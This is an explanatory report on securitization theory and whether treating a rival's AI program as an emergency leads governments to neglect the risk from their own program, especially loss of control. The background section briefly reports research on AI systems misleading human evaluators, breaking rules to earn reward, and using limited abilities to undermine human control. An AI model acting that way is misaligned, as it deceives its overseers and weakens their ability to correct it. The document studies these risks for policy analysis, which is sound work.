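# Securitization and the neglect of self-inflicted risk: how treating a rival's AI program as an emergency shapes official risk assessment

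## Background: the rival's program, one's own program, and what counts as neglect

The United States and China are the two main developers of advanced artificial intelligence, and they compete for supremacy in it. A rival's program can be a threat because a state that pulled far ahead might coerce or defeat the others. A state's own program can also be dangerous, because its engineers may build a system that they cannot control and that causes harm without any foreign attack. Some scholars suspect that when a government describes a rival's program as a threat to national survival, its official assessments give too little weight, or none, to the danger from its own program. Testing this hypothesis requires a way to tell neglect from an honest judgement that the danger is small.

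Much of the language of survival and victory comes from the American side. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites that recommendation as one sign that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States. In September 2026 a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down, as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, had urged a day earlier so that safety measures could catch up. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville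 and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Anthropic makes a version of the same argument in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, saying that democracies must lead in AI and that Chinese labs are not far behind.

China's program carries the same kind of danger for China. Policymakers there have been preparing for some of the risks that worry American researchers, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Two months later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a further understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent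 says*, 2026). Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), partly because they do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Officials therefore have to estimate the size of the rival's threat, just as they do the danger at home.

### Misalignment, loss of control and self-inflicted risk

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Developers train modern systems instead of writing out their behavior line by line, and training can go wrong without malice in at least two ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with experiments. Sometimes developers reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was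 correct, but no better at being correct. Sometimes the system draws the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers taught an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Rendall and colleagues add newer evidence of systems that, to earn reward, knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them. They also cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

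Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues apply the term only when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They name three conditions: the system must be capable of undermining human control, it must tend to use that capability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Misalignment makes the harmful tendency more likely, but a misaligned system that its owners can still switch off is not a case of loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts passive cases, in which people cede control that no system tried to take. It reports evidence that today's systems use limited control-undermining abilities in certain scenarios. That evidence concerns component skills and does not establish that current systems could bring about a full loss of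 control.

Experts disagree widely about how likely the full version of this danger is, so governments have no agreed estimate to rely on. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will detect the problem in time.

Self-inflicted risk is the chance that a state's own program harms the state or the world without any hostile act by a rival. Loss of control is its gravest form, but there are others. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. If a rival steals a model and attacks with it, the harm is not self-inflicted under this definition, because the attack is a hostile act by a rival.

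Haste probably increases the hazard. Rendall and colleagues argue that AGI is quicker and easier to build without regard for safety than with it, so a race rewards developers who skip safety work. A race also leaves less time for research on alignment (making systems pursue the aims people intend), draws money away from it and encourages secrecy. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly warns that competition between companies or countries can lead them to accept larger risks to stay ahead. These arguments are based on incentives, so they indicate the direction of the effect but not its size.

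### Official risk assessments

In an official risk assessment, a government states which dangers it faces and how serious they are. The best-known American example is the Annual Threat Assessment, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes on behalf of all US intelligence agencies. Its readers include the President, the Cabinet, policymakers and the armed forces, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). The 2026 edition describes AI as a defining technology of the century and China as the most capable competitor, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Strategies can also contain risk assessments, and the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy may be an example.

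Security offices in the United States often think about risk with a rule of thumb, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sets out as follows:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

The formula for risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat covers the actors, intentions and capabilities that could lead to harm, vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let the harm through, and consequence is the damage. The formula fits a hostile state well but fits a self-inflicted hazard badly, because there may be no enemy to count as the threat. An analyst who enters zero for threat gets zero for risk, however weak the oversight or severe the damage. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, treats the formula as a heuristic, not a literal equation. It also says that weak oversight can turn a highly autonomous AI system into the threat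 itself. Counting the system as the threat would avoid the zero, but only if the analyst thinks to do it.

### Telling neglect from judgement

A government that gives its home-made hazard two lines may have ignored it. It may also have studied the matter for a year and concluded that two lines were enough. The way to tell these apart is to look for the reasoning, and a four-step scale records how much of it an official assessment contains:

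1. The home-made hazard is absent. The assessment covers the rival's program and never treats the state's own as a source of danger.
2. The hazard is mentioned. The authors acknowledge it, perhaps with a promise to build safe systems, but their ranking of dangers would be the same without it.
3. The hazard is compared with the rival's threat, but without an estimate. The authors set the two side by side and may say which worries them more.
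4. The hazard is estimated separately for each policy under consideration, such as racing ahead or going more slowly.

An assessment at step 4 is a considered judgement even if its estimate of the risk is tiny. The estimate can be a range, which would be more honest than a single figure given how much the experts disagree. An assessment at step 1 or 2 counts as neglect if the government had reason to know about the hazard. In September 2026, for example, Trump acknowledged that AI carries risks and said that winning would help to address them. Had he written this in an official assessment, it would have been at step 2, because it mentions the risk but nothing in the argument depends on the risk's size. Step 3 is an advance on steps 1 and 2, though the example below shows how little it can settle.

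The scale measures individual documents, and an office may leave the risk from its own country's program out of a document because another office covers it. The government as a whole neglects the risk only if no office covers it. A low step on the scale also does not prove that the policy was wrong. Rendall and colleagues call any analysis of an AI race that ignores loss of control "drastically incomplete", but a more complete analysis might still support the same policy.

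### A worked example

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A state must choose between racing and a slower pace. Its analysts consider two bad outcomes, domination by the rival and a catastrophe caused by the state's own program. For simplicity, the outcomes are mutually exclusive and equally bad.

| | Racing | Slower pace |
|---|---|---|
| Rival dominates | 10% | 18% |
| Catastrophe from the state's own program | 15% | 4% |
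| Either outcome | 25% | 22% |

Analysts who list only the danger from the rival compare 10 with 18 in the first row and recommend racing, while those who also list the danger from their own program compare 25 with 22 in the last row and recommend the slower pace. The first group's mistake is leaving out the row for their own program, since their arithmetic is correct and they haven't exaggerated the rival.

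The general condition is short. Racing adds some self-inflicted risk (here 15 − 4 = 11 points) and removes some rival risk (here 18 − 10 = 8 points). Let *s* stand for how bad the home-made catastrophe is compared with domination by the rival, so that *s* = 1 means equally bad. Racing is the worse policy when

*s* × (self-inflicted risk added) > (rival risk removed)

With these numbers, that means 11 × *s* > 8, so racing is the worse choice whenever *s* is above about 0.73. People disagree sharply about *s*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Anyone who believed it would set *s* below 1. Someone who expects loss of control to cause human extinction, and thinks people could outlive foreign domination, would set it well above 1.

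If the rival is closer behind than the analysts thought, the slower pace might leave a 24% chance of domination instead of 18%. The total risk would then be 28% for the slower pace and 25% for racing, so racing would be the safer choice even with the risk from one's own program fully counted. A complete assessment can therefore favor either pace.

The two versions also show the weakness of step 3. In both, a state that races faces more danger from its own program (15%) than from its rival (10%). An official could truthfully report this in either case, but the better policy differs. Choosing the better policy requires knowing how much each danger changes between policies, and only an assessment at step 4 includes that.

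Some advocates of racing have considered the hazard. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use part of the lead to work on alignment. In the terms of the example, he expected a lead to lower the 15%. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed a good deal, including that China would not launch a preventive war and that Washington, once ahead, would make safety a priority. They disagree about what number belongs in the table, and an official assessment ought to include this kind of disagreement.

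Real tables would be more complicated. If the two outcomes were independent instead of exclusive, the original totals would be 23.5% and about 21.3%, and the slower pace would still have the lower total. Other complications could matter more. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the belief that drives a race also makes the race more dangerous. A superintelligence that would give its owner a decisive military advantage could also do enormous damage once out of control, and it would probably have to pursue goals autonomously, which makes losing control more likely. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that loss of control is. But their argument implies that analysts who raise their estimate for the rival's program because AI is more powerful than they had assumed should also re-examine the estimates for their own.

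The rival may also have an accident of its own, a risk the table omits. This risk cancels out if it is the same under both policies, but it may not be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that most of the catastrophic risks are already present when only the adversary races, which weakens the case for holding back alone. They add that a state's own conduct influences whether the adversary races. To the extent that racing prompts the adversary to race, it also raises the risk of an accident in the rival's program.

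Four proposed causes could explain why a government would stop at the first row. The first is the logic of security language: once officials present an issue as a matter of survival, they look for an enemy to defend against, and a hazard of their own making doesn't involve one. The second is threat inflation, in which people present the danger from the rival as greater or more certain than the evidence supports, so other risks seem small by comparison. The third is crisis decision-making, in which pressure and fear narrow the attention of leaders and their advisers to the adversary. The fourth is the division of work among government offices, which can leave many analysts studying the rival's program and nobody assigned to assess the government's own.

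## How an issue becomes a matter of survival: securitization theory

The suspicion that security language steers attention toward enemies rests on securitization theory, which a group of researchers known as the Copenhagen School developed from the late 1980s. Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Ole Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) set out the main idea, and *Security* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, built it into a general framework.

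The theory grew out of a debate about what counts as a security issue. During the 1980s many writers wanted to add the environment, economic welfare and migration to the traditional list of military dangers. Wæver thought that such a list would never end, because almost anything politically desirable could go on it. He also thought these writers had not asked what makes something a security problem. His answer was that someone with authority declares it to be one. Philosophers of language use the term "speech act" for an utterance that does something, such as a promise or a bet. On Wæver's account, an official who calls an issue a matter of national security performs a speech act that moves the issue out of ordinary debate and claims a special right to use whatever means will stop the danger.

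### The parts of a securitization

A hypothetical speech can illustrate the parts of securitization. A president tells the legislature that a rival state will have a decisive AI system within two years. The president says that the country will lose its independence if it comes second, and that the only way to win is an emergency law exempting domestic developers from safety testing.

The president is the securitizing actor. Anyone may try to play this role, but Wæver held that normally only elites speaking for an institution succeed. He warned that people in power can always try to take control of an issue by calling it a security problem, and he saw no easy way to prevent this abuse.

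The referent object is what the president wants to protect, here the state. Wæver's essay ties the concept closely to the state because he thought that "individual security" and "global security" had no established practice behind them. He added only society, which survives by keeping its identity, as a state does by keeping its sovereignty. The 1998 book is broader, covering five sectors that Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists as military, environmental, economic, societal and political. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) note that scholars now accept referent objects from the individual up to humanity as a whole, which is the usual referent object in macrosecuritization.

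The threat has to be existential, which for a state means that it could end the state's ability to govern itself. Such a threat takes priority over all others because a conquered state can no longer decide any other question. A persuasive speaker also gives the threat a plot. According to E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, the plot includes a point of no return and a way out. In the invented speech, the two-year deadline is the point of no return and the emergency law is the way out.

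So far the president has made only a securitizing move, an attempt to present the issue in this way. It succeeds if the relevant audience accepts it, which here means the legislature, though the courts, the armed forces and the public may matter too. Wæver's best example of failure is the collapse of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades their leaders had been able to call unrest a threat to the system and suppress it. That year the audience that counted, a small group around the leaders inside the regime, stopped believing in the system, and nobody wanted to step forward and make the call to order.

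Acceptance leads to extraordinary measures, which can include secrecy, emergency powers and the suspension of ordinary procedure. The president in the example asks for an exemption from safety rules, but a securitizing actor could also ask for money, conscription or a ban.

Some moves have better chances than others. Masaryk University's *Copenhagen school*, a set of lecture slides, lists three facilitating conditions from the 1998 book:

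- The speaker follows the grammar of security, saying that something faces a threat to its existence and that only emergency measures will save it.
- The speaker has authority with the audience.
- Features of the alleged threat, known independently of the speech, make the claim easier to believe.

The last condition is easier to meet for claims about rivals. A speaker can point to a foreign government's army, spies and history of quarrels, while someone warning about misalignment can point to laboratory results and some incidents. Wæver compares a securitizing move to raising a bet, because the speaker stakes the authority of the state on one issue and loses some of it if the move fails. He adds that small states often avoid the word "security" for problems they can do nothing about, as Finland did with the Soviet Union.

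### Why the theory leaves the reality of the threat open

Securitization theorists study what happens when someone calls an issue a threat to survival, and leave open whether it is one. Wæver gives two reasons for this. Speakers often invoke survival when it is not at stake, and doing so still has political effects. An audience that believes an invasion is coming grants emergency powers whether or not it is. He also thought that every attempt to define a people's "objective interests" independently of what its elites declare had failed.

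The theory also separates how bad a danger is from how a government ought to handle it. A government may face a grave danger and still do better to treat it as an economic or technical problem. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* quotes Wæver's later formulation, in which security is a quality of how threats are handled, not of the threats themselves. In his usage, people have security when they see a security problem and have a response to it, and insecurity when they see the problem but have no response. When they see no such problem, neither word applies, and Wæver regards this condition as better than security.

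Evidence that a government has securitized a rival's AI program therefore does not establish how large a threat the rival poses. A researcher can show securitization by establishing how officials made the claim and how their audience received it, but has to compare official claims with the available evidence about the rival to show threat inflation. Securitization can occur without threat inflation. A government might describe its rival's program accurately, treat it as an emergency, and leave its own program out of the assessment.

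### Returning an issue to normal politics, or securitizing it justly

Wæver preferred what he called desecuritization, which means moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary bargaining. He summed it up as "less security, more politics". His model was the détente of the 1970s, when West Germany tried to make the communist governments feel safer so that they would have less excuse to treat contact with the West as a threat. The peace researcher Egbert Jahn described the task as turning threats into challenges. Wæver says détente arguably softened the Eastern systems and prepared the way for 1989.

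Near the end of the essay, he allows that politicians may sometimes need securitization to prevent something worse, such as the return of rivalry among Europe's great powers.

Rita Floyd, a security scholar based in Britain, argued in 2011 that a securitization can be just if it meets three conditions. There must be an objective existential threat, the referent object must be morally legitimate, which she ties to human well-being, and the response must be appropriate to the threat and sincerely meant. The first condition brings back the question of whether the threat is real, which Wæver had set aside. Her 2019 book added further conditions, including that the expected good of securitizing outweigh the expected harm.

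To justify an emergency AI program by her standard, a government would have to count the harm that the program itself might do. Officials would therefore have to estimate the self-inflicted risk of both racing and going more slowly. On this view, securitization is compatible with a full risk assessment, and a just securitization requires one.

### Disputes about audience, context and routine

Most critics accept that security is partly a matter of what people say and do, but they disagree about the mechanism. Thierry Balzacq objected to the comparison with promises. By convention, someone who says the right words in the right setting has made a promise, whereas persuading a legislature that the country is in mortal danger depends on what the listeners already fear, what they want from the speaker and events outside the room. Balzacq therefore put the audience and the context at the center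 of his account, and he distinguished formal support, such as a parliamentary vote, from moral support among the wider public.

Nobody has settled who the audience is. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* calls for clearer ways to identify the people whom a speaker has to persuade, and cites a warning by Balzacq and two co-authors that researchers will otherwise struggle to say which explanation is better. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, would drop the requirement that an audience approve. On her definition, a securitization succeeds when someone identifies a threat that justifies a response, that person or someone acting on their instructions changes behavior, and the securitizing actor justifies the change by citing the threat.

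The choice of definition changes which real cases count as successful securitization. If the president in the example fails to persuade the legislature but suspends the testing rules by decree, citing the rival, Floyd would count this as a success, while a researcher who required the legislature's consent would count it as a failed move. This sort of ambiguity helps explain the "problematic range of contradictory empirical applications" that Stritzel (2007) criticizes. Floyd's test is easier to apply to official documents, because officials usually record their measures and reasons but seldom record who was persuaded.

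McDonald argues in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* that the framework is too narrow in three ways. It concentrates on the speech of dominant actors, looks only at the moment when they intervene, and treats naming threats as the only way people construct security. The Paris School, associated with Didier Bigo, takes the first two criticisms further. Its members study police forces, border guards and intelligence services, and find that these agencies construct security through databases, watch lists, training and budgets, often with no dramatic speech and no suspension of the rules. Croft's survey of European security theories lists Bigo and Jef Huysmans's version separately, as "insecuritization" theory.

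If Bigo is right about how security work is done, a government could neglect the risks of its own AI program without anyone declaring an emergency. An analyst whose training, contacts and reporting forms all concern foreign programs will write about those programs. Researchers who read only speeches would miss the role of routine and might attribute its effects to rhetoric.

Bill McSweeney, who named the Copenhagen School in a critical 1996 article, argued that Buzan and Wæver wrote as if a society had a single settled identity that others could threaten, when its members keep making and disputing that identity. Wæver had partly recognized the problem, writing that society "never speaks, it is only there to be spoken for" and warning that neo-Nazis could claim to be defending it. The criticism matters for self-inflicted hazards because some people in a country impose them on others. The engineers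 who build a system, the officials who want it quickly and the public who would suffer if it failed are different people. A speaker who treats them as one "we" facing a foreign "they" has no obvious way to describe harm that some of them do to the rest.

### Threat framing, risk framing and normal politics

Unlike the president's speech, government warnings about floods, financial crises and unsafe medicines usually name no enemy and do not call for suspending the rules. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argues that this kind of talk has its own grammar. People who speak of threats point to direct causes of harm, such as a hostile army. People who speak of risks point to conditions that make harm possible, such as a town built on a flood plain, and recommend long-term precaution.

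Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify American texts about AI using a three-way comparison adapted from Mark Rhinard and colleagues' research on climate adaptation. The first three rows of the table below paraphrase that comparison, and the last row adds an invented example.

| | Threat framing | Risk framing | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something whose survival is at stake | Conditions that could lead to harm | A matter that government can measure and adjust |
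| What the speaker proposes | Defense against an external threat | Better governance and greater resilience | The most benefit after trade-offs with other goods |
| What the framing justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautions, including safety margins | Compromises between goals |
| Example | Suspend testing rules in order to beat the rival | Require tests before each more capable system | Weigh the cost of testing against faster growth |

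Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the middle column "risk-based securitization", but Corry maintains that risk politics is not securitization at all. Corry's usage is clearer here because the hypothesis about neglect concerns the left-hand column. The claim that "securitizing AI" makes governments ignore accidents is vague unless the person making it specifies which column they mean.

Loss of control fits the middle column well. An official can work on all three conditions for it without knowing of any hostile plan, by testing whether AI systems can undermine human control, studying how likely they are to do so, and limiting their deployment.

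Risk framing has drawbacks too. An emergency may end, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that risk framing can spread a vague and permanent sense of insecurity, so that people come to accept danger as normal and begin to police themselves. They would prefer AI to move gradually from risk framing into ordinary policymaking, though they admit that rivalry between states makes this hard.

### Deriving the prediction

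The hypothesis about neglect can now be put as an argument in five steps.

1. A government accepts a threat framing of its rival's AI program. Its officials then need an enemy to defend against, a reason to hurry and permission to set constraints aside.
2. The hazard of the state's own program supplies no enemy. Nobody at the laboratory intends the harm, and it does not come from abroad.
3. Urgency is no help against the hazard and probably increases it.
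4. The remedy consists of more constraint, in the form of tests, outside review and someone with the authority to stop the project. These take time, and officials have just accepted that there is no time.
5. An official who raises the hazard is therefore arguing against the measures that the emergency justified. Colleagues have little reason to welcome the point, and an assessment organized around the enemy has no natural place for it.

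Michael Williams's 2003 article, as summarized by E-International Relations, supports the first step. Williams reads the Copenhagen School as describing a specific rhetorical structure, in which a speaker presents an existential threat, creates a political enemy and proposes emergency action that breaks free of the rules. Wæver traces this pattern to war. He follows Clausewitz's account, in which each side tests the other's will and the first rule for both is to commit all their forces. Wæver thinks leaders carry this logic into other fields when they declare a security problem there. In such a contest, a commander who holds back forces for fear of an accident at home seems to be helping the other side.

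Wæver comes closest to stating the hypothesis directly in his discussion of the environment, which concerns pollution rather than technology. He gives several reasons to doubt that activists should call environmental damage a security problem. Environmental harm is mostly unintentional, whereas the field of security has always dealt with contests between wills. The security label also invites centralized defense by the state, which the political scientist Richard Moss thought inappropriate for most environmental problems. And it encourages people to think in terms of "us" and "them" and to look for threats beyond the border, which, Wæver writes with a reference to Moss, is likely to "direct attention away from one's own contributions". The hypothesis makes the same prediction about a state's own unsafe AI systems. But Wæver and Moss were reasoning about a concept, and neither measured where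 anyone's attention went.

If the argument holds, official documents should show two patterns. First, the more strongly a document frames the rival's program as a threat, the less it should contain about the dangers of the state's own program. Second, the dangers of the state's own program that involve an enemy should still be included. An assessment written in threat language might cover foreign spies stealing a model or terrorists misusing it in detail, but include very little about the same model escaping its developers' control. The second pattern is more distinctive because, if both kinds of danger were equally absent, a simpler explanation, such as a general lack of interest in AI safety, would work as well.

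### Gaps in the derivation

Wæver's own cases count against the assumption in step 2 that a threat framing needs a foreign enemy. The communist governments of Eastern Europe feared unrest from below and constantly securitized it, so a securitized danger can come from inside the country. Those governments did have opponents with intentions, unlike a state worried about its own engineers' mistakes. But Wæver also describes politicians after the Cold War who justified military alliances by citing uncertainty and instability, without naming an adversary, and others who warned that Europe could break up into small, hostile states. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It identifies no hostile government, yet Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify it as a threat framing.

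Securitization might still be harder to achieve without an enemy. Climate change is a possible example. Oels (2012) reports that its securitization failed by the Copenhagen School's criteria, since governments did not adopt extraordinary measures or undemocratic procedures. One would expect this from step 2, but it is weak evidence because governments had other reasons not to act, above all the cost of cutting emissions. A single failure cannot show whether the lack of an enemy contributed.

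The claim in step 4 that emergency measures loosen constraints also needs to specify who is constrained. A securitizing actor usually wants fewer constraints on the government, which may use that freedom to constrain private companies more tightly. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that a system for registering, monitoring and controlling every AI system above some level of capability would probably require securitization first, because ordinary politics would not support it. They also name loss of control among the dangers that a state could treat as a threat to its own security, with benefits for other states. Where private firms build the most advanced systems, emergency powers could therefore make the home program safer. The derivation is stronger where the state builds the system itself or has made its policy depend on the companies' speed.

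Calling something a security issue can also support self-restraint by governments. Wæver recounts that during German unification, the major powers shared a fear of losing control of events. Each drew up a plan for Europe that required some self-control from everyone, and they called this self-control "security". The mood passed once the settlement was in place, but the episode shows that talk of security does not always push governments to do more, and faster.

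The largest gap lies between steps 4 and 5. Securitization theorists explain how a claim about one danger gains acceptance, but it doesn't follow that other dangers then drop out of official assessments. A government can treat several dangers as emergencies at once. A post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva makes the broader complaint that securitization describes a process but falls well short of "a fully specified causal theory". To explain the neglect, one has to add that the assessors have limited attention, fear for their careers, or haven't been given the task. These are claims about psychology and organizations, and they could be true in some ministries but not others.

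Wæver's rule that a threat to survival comes before everything else does not explain why an assessment would omit the hazard at home. It implies that officials will rank other dangers below the rival, but they could do so and still estimate those dangers carefully. The rule also does not determine which danger comes first when the hazard at home could itself end the state. A severe loss of control over AI would leave a government with no other questions to decide, just as a conquest would, so by Wæver's reasoning it should have the same priority.

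## When the state and humanity compete as the thing to be protected

A severe loss of control over AI could harm every country, so an official who wants to treat it as a matter of survival can name either the state or humanity as the thing to protect. The choice affects where people look for the danger. The obvious threat to a state is another state, but anyone defending humanity has to count every advanced AI program, including their own country's, as a possible source of harm.

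### Why states make easier referent objects

Securitization theorists long concentrated on what they call the middle level of world politics, where states and other organized groups treat each other as friends or enemies. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, recall two reasons to expect most securitization there. Organized groups can easily cast each other as threats, and anyone who wants to protect individuals or the whole world has trouble finding an audience. A president who warns about a rival can ask a legislature for money and troops, but because humanity has no legislature, someone who warns on its behalf must persuade many governments one at a time.

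Buzan and Wæver call securitization above the middle level macrosecuritization. Humanity is the largest possible referent object at this scale, but not the only one. During the Cold War, leaders on both sides claimed to defend a whole group of countries, the free world or the socialist camp, and their audiences accepted such claims for decades. A macrosecuritization this strong can also restrain smaller conflicts. Deogin (2024) observes in *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the Cold War often limited regional rivalries. Scale is therefore not the main obstacle to securitizing humanity. The free world and the socialist camp each had a definite enemy in the other, but humanity has none unless people accept a technology or a natural process as one.

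### Sears's theory of failure

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, wrote his dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), on how the state and humanity compete as the thing to be protected. He asked why states fail to mobilize against dangers that could destroy civilization or end the human species. According to Lecavalier (2023), he defended it in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so his material on AI predates most of the current race.

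In his definition of macrosecuritization failure, which Deogin quotes, someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action. States then do too little to reduce or neutralize the danger. This is a stricter test than the Copenhagen School's, because governments that believe a warning but do too little about it have still failed. Anyone who applies it must judge how much action would have been enough, and therefore how large the danger is, a judgment Wæver deliberately avoided.

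According to the dissertation's abstract, which appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, no world authority can declare an emergency for humanity, so the great powers have to do it together. Inside each of them, some people argue that a technology endangers everyone, while others argue that the nation will be at a rival's mercy if it falls behind. When leaders accept the national argument, they put their own country's power first and the great powers reach no consensus. In Sears's words, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". Sears thinks three conditions decide which argument leaders accept: the stability of the distribution of power among states, the interests of the advocates on each side and their influence over officials, and what the leaders already believe about threats.

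In another paper, Sears counts a state as a great power if its capabilities could destroy humanity, and identifies three: China, Russia and the United States. On that definition, the governments that must agree to protect humanity also own the main hazards.

Deogin lists ten cases from the dissertation and describes four as at least partly successful. The abstract presents three as case studies: atomic energy (1942–1946), biological weapons (1968–1972) and AI (from 2014). The classification in the middle column below is this report's, not Sears's.

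| Case | How the harm would come about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | Hostile use | Not successful |
| Proliferation of nuclear weapons | Hostile use | Partial success |
| Biological weapons | Hostile use | Partial success |
| Ozone hole | By-product of industry | Partial success |
| Nuclear winter | Side effect of hostile use | Partial success |
| Global warming | By-product of industry | Not successful |
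| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Hostile use | Not successful |
| Artificial intelligence | Hostile use or loss of control | Not successful |
| Climate emergency | By-product of industry | Not successful |
| Biodiversity loss | By-product of farming and industry | Not successful |

### What the cases can establish

In all ten cases, someone had already warned of a threat to humanity, because states can't ignore a warning that no one has given. If rivalry sometimes keeps people from issuing such warnings, the cases understate its effect. Sears also included successes, so he can compare them with the failures. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946 but signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972. But these two cases differed in the weapons involved as well as the framing. States that already had nuclear weapons gave up much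 less by renouncing biological weapons than they would have by renouncing nuclear ones.

Researchers also disagree about how well macrosecuritization has worked. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), Uchaev and Kvartalnov hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far, although Sears finds partial success in two of the nuclear cases. They also explain the failures differently, arguing that policymakers who work within a system of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, which roughly means coming to see them as permanent. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) makes a related argument that the routine of nuclear deterrence is hard to abandon because it gives states a stable sense of who they are.

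Rivalry may cause both the framing and the failure. Two governments that distrust each other will talk about national survival, and they will also refuse to disarm because each fears the other will cheat. If distrust alone produces the failure, persuading officials to speak of humanity would change only their vocabulary. Stephen Clare raises this problem in a comment on Deogin's essay, which he says presents a choice between narratives and leaves out incentives. The same objection applies partly to Sears, since the distribution of power is one of his own conditions.

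All four partial successes came during the Cold War, which counts against any simple link between rivalry and failure. States opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The warnings about nuclear winter came in the 1980s, and governments agreed to protect the ozone layer in 1987. Uchaev and Kvartalnov count the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992 as a failure, even though the rivalry was ending by then. Sears could answer that the stability of the balance of power matters more than hostility, and that the balance was steadier around 1970 than in 1946 or 1991. A simpler explanation is how much states had to give up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five nuclear powers of the time keep their arsenals, and manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer far more easily than economies could give up coal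 and oil.

Nuclear winter is the most interesting of the four for self-inflicted risk. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests, including the attacker's, so a nuclear strike could be a catastrophe for the country that launched it even if the enemy never fired back. Scientists made this argument during a tense phase of the Cold War and, according to Sears, had some success. Evidently a government can listen to warnings that its own weapons endanger it, even in the middle of a rivalry.

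Sears explains why states don't act, not why they leave hazards out of their assessments. Governments have sponsored and approved decades of detailed reports on global warming while doing, by his standard, too little about it. A government could likewise estimate the risk of its own AI program carefully and race anyway. His cases therefore support the claim that national framings accompany weak collective action, but they are only indirect evidence that such framings lead governments to omit a hazard from official documents.

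### Early disagreement and slow accumulation

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, published in the *European Journal of International Relations* in January 2026, builds on Sears's work to explain why states adopted the atomic bomb and have kept it. It adds two reasons for macrosecuritisation failure that depend less on how leaders talk about rivals.

One is early disagreement about the danger. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted countries to put atomic energy under joint control, and some went as far as proposing a world government. President Truman was not fully convinced, however, and Stalin apparently gave the idea no thought. By the time most people recognized the danger, states had built their alliances, armed forces and strategies around the bomb, and giving it up had become hard. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a society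 can most easily change course on a technology when it knows least about the harm.

The other reason is that the risk is low in any one year but accumulates. Many people believe that nuclear deterrence makes major war rarer but far worse when it happens. Today's leaders and citizens get most of the benefit, while much of the expected harm falls on other countries and later generations. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said that nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most didn't name it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and colleagues suggested in 1986 that people saw nuclear war as far in the future and beyond their control.

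Suppose the chance of catastrophe is *p* every year and the years are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, an invented figure, this comes to about 4% over a four-year presidential term, 40% over fifty years and 63% over a century. An analyst who writes a new threat assessment each year and looks only twelve months ahead would find a 1% risk every time, and could always rank it below more pressing dangers without misjudging the coming year.

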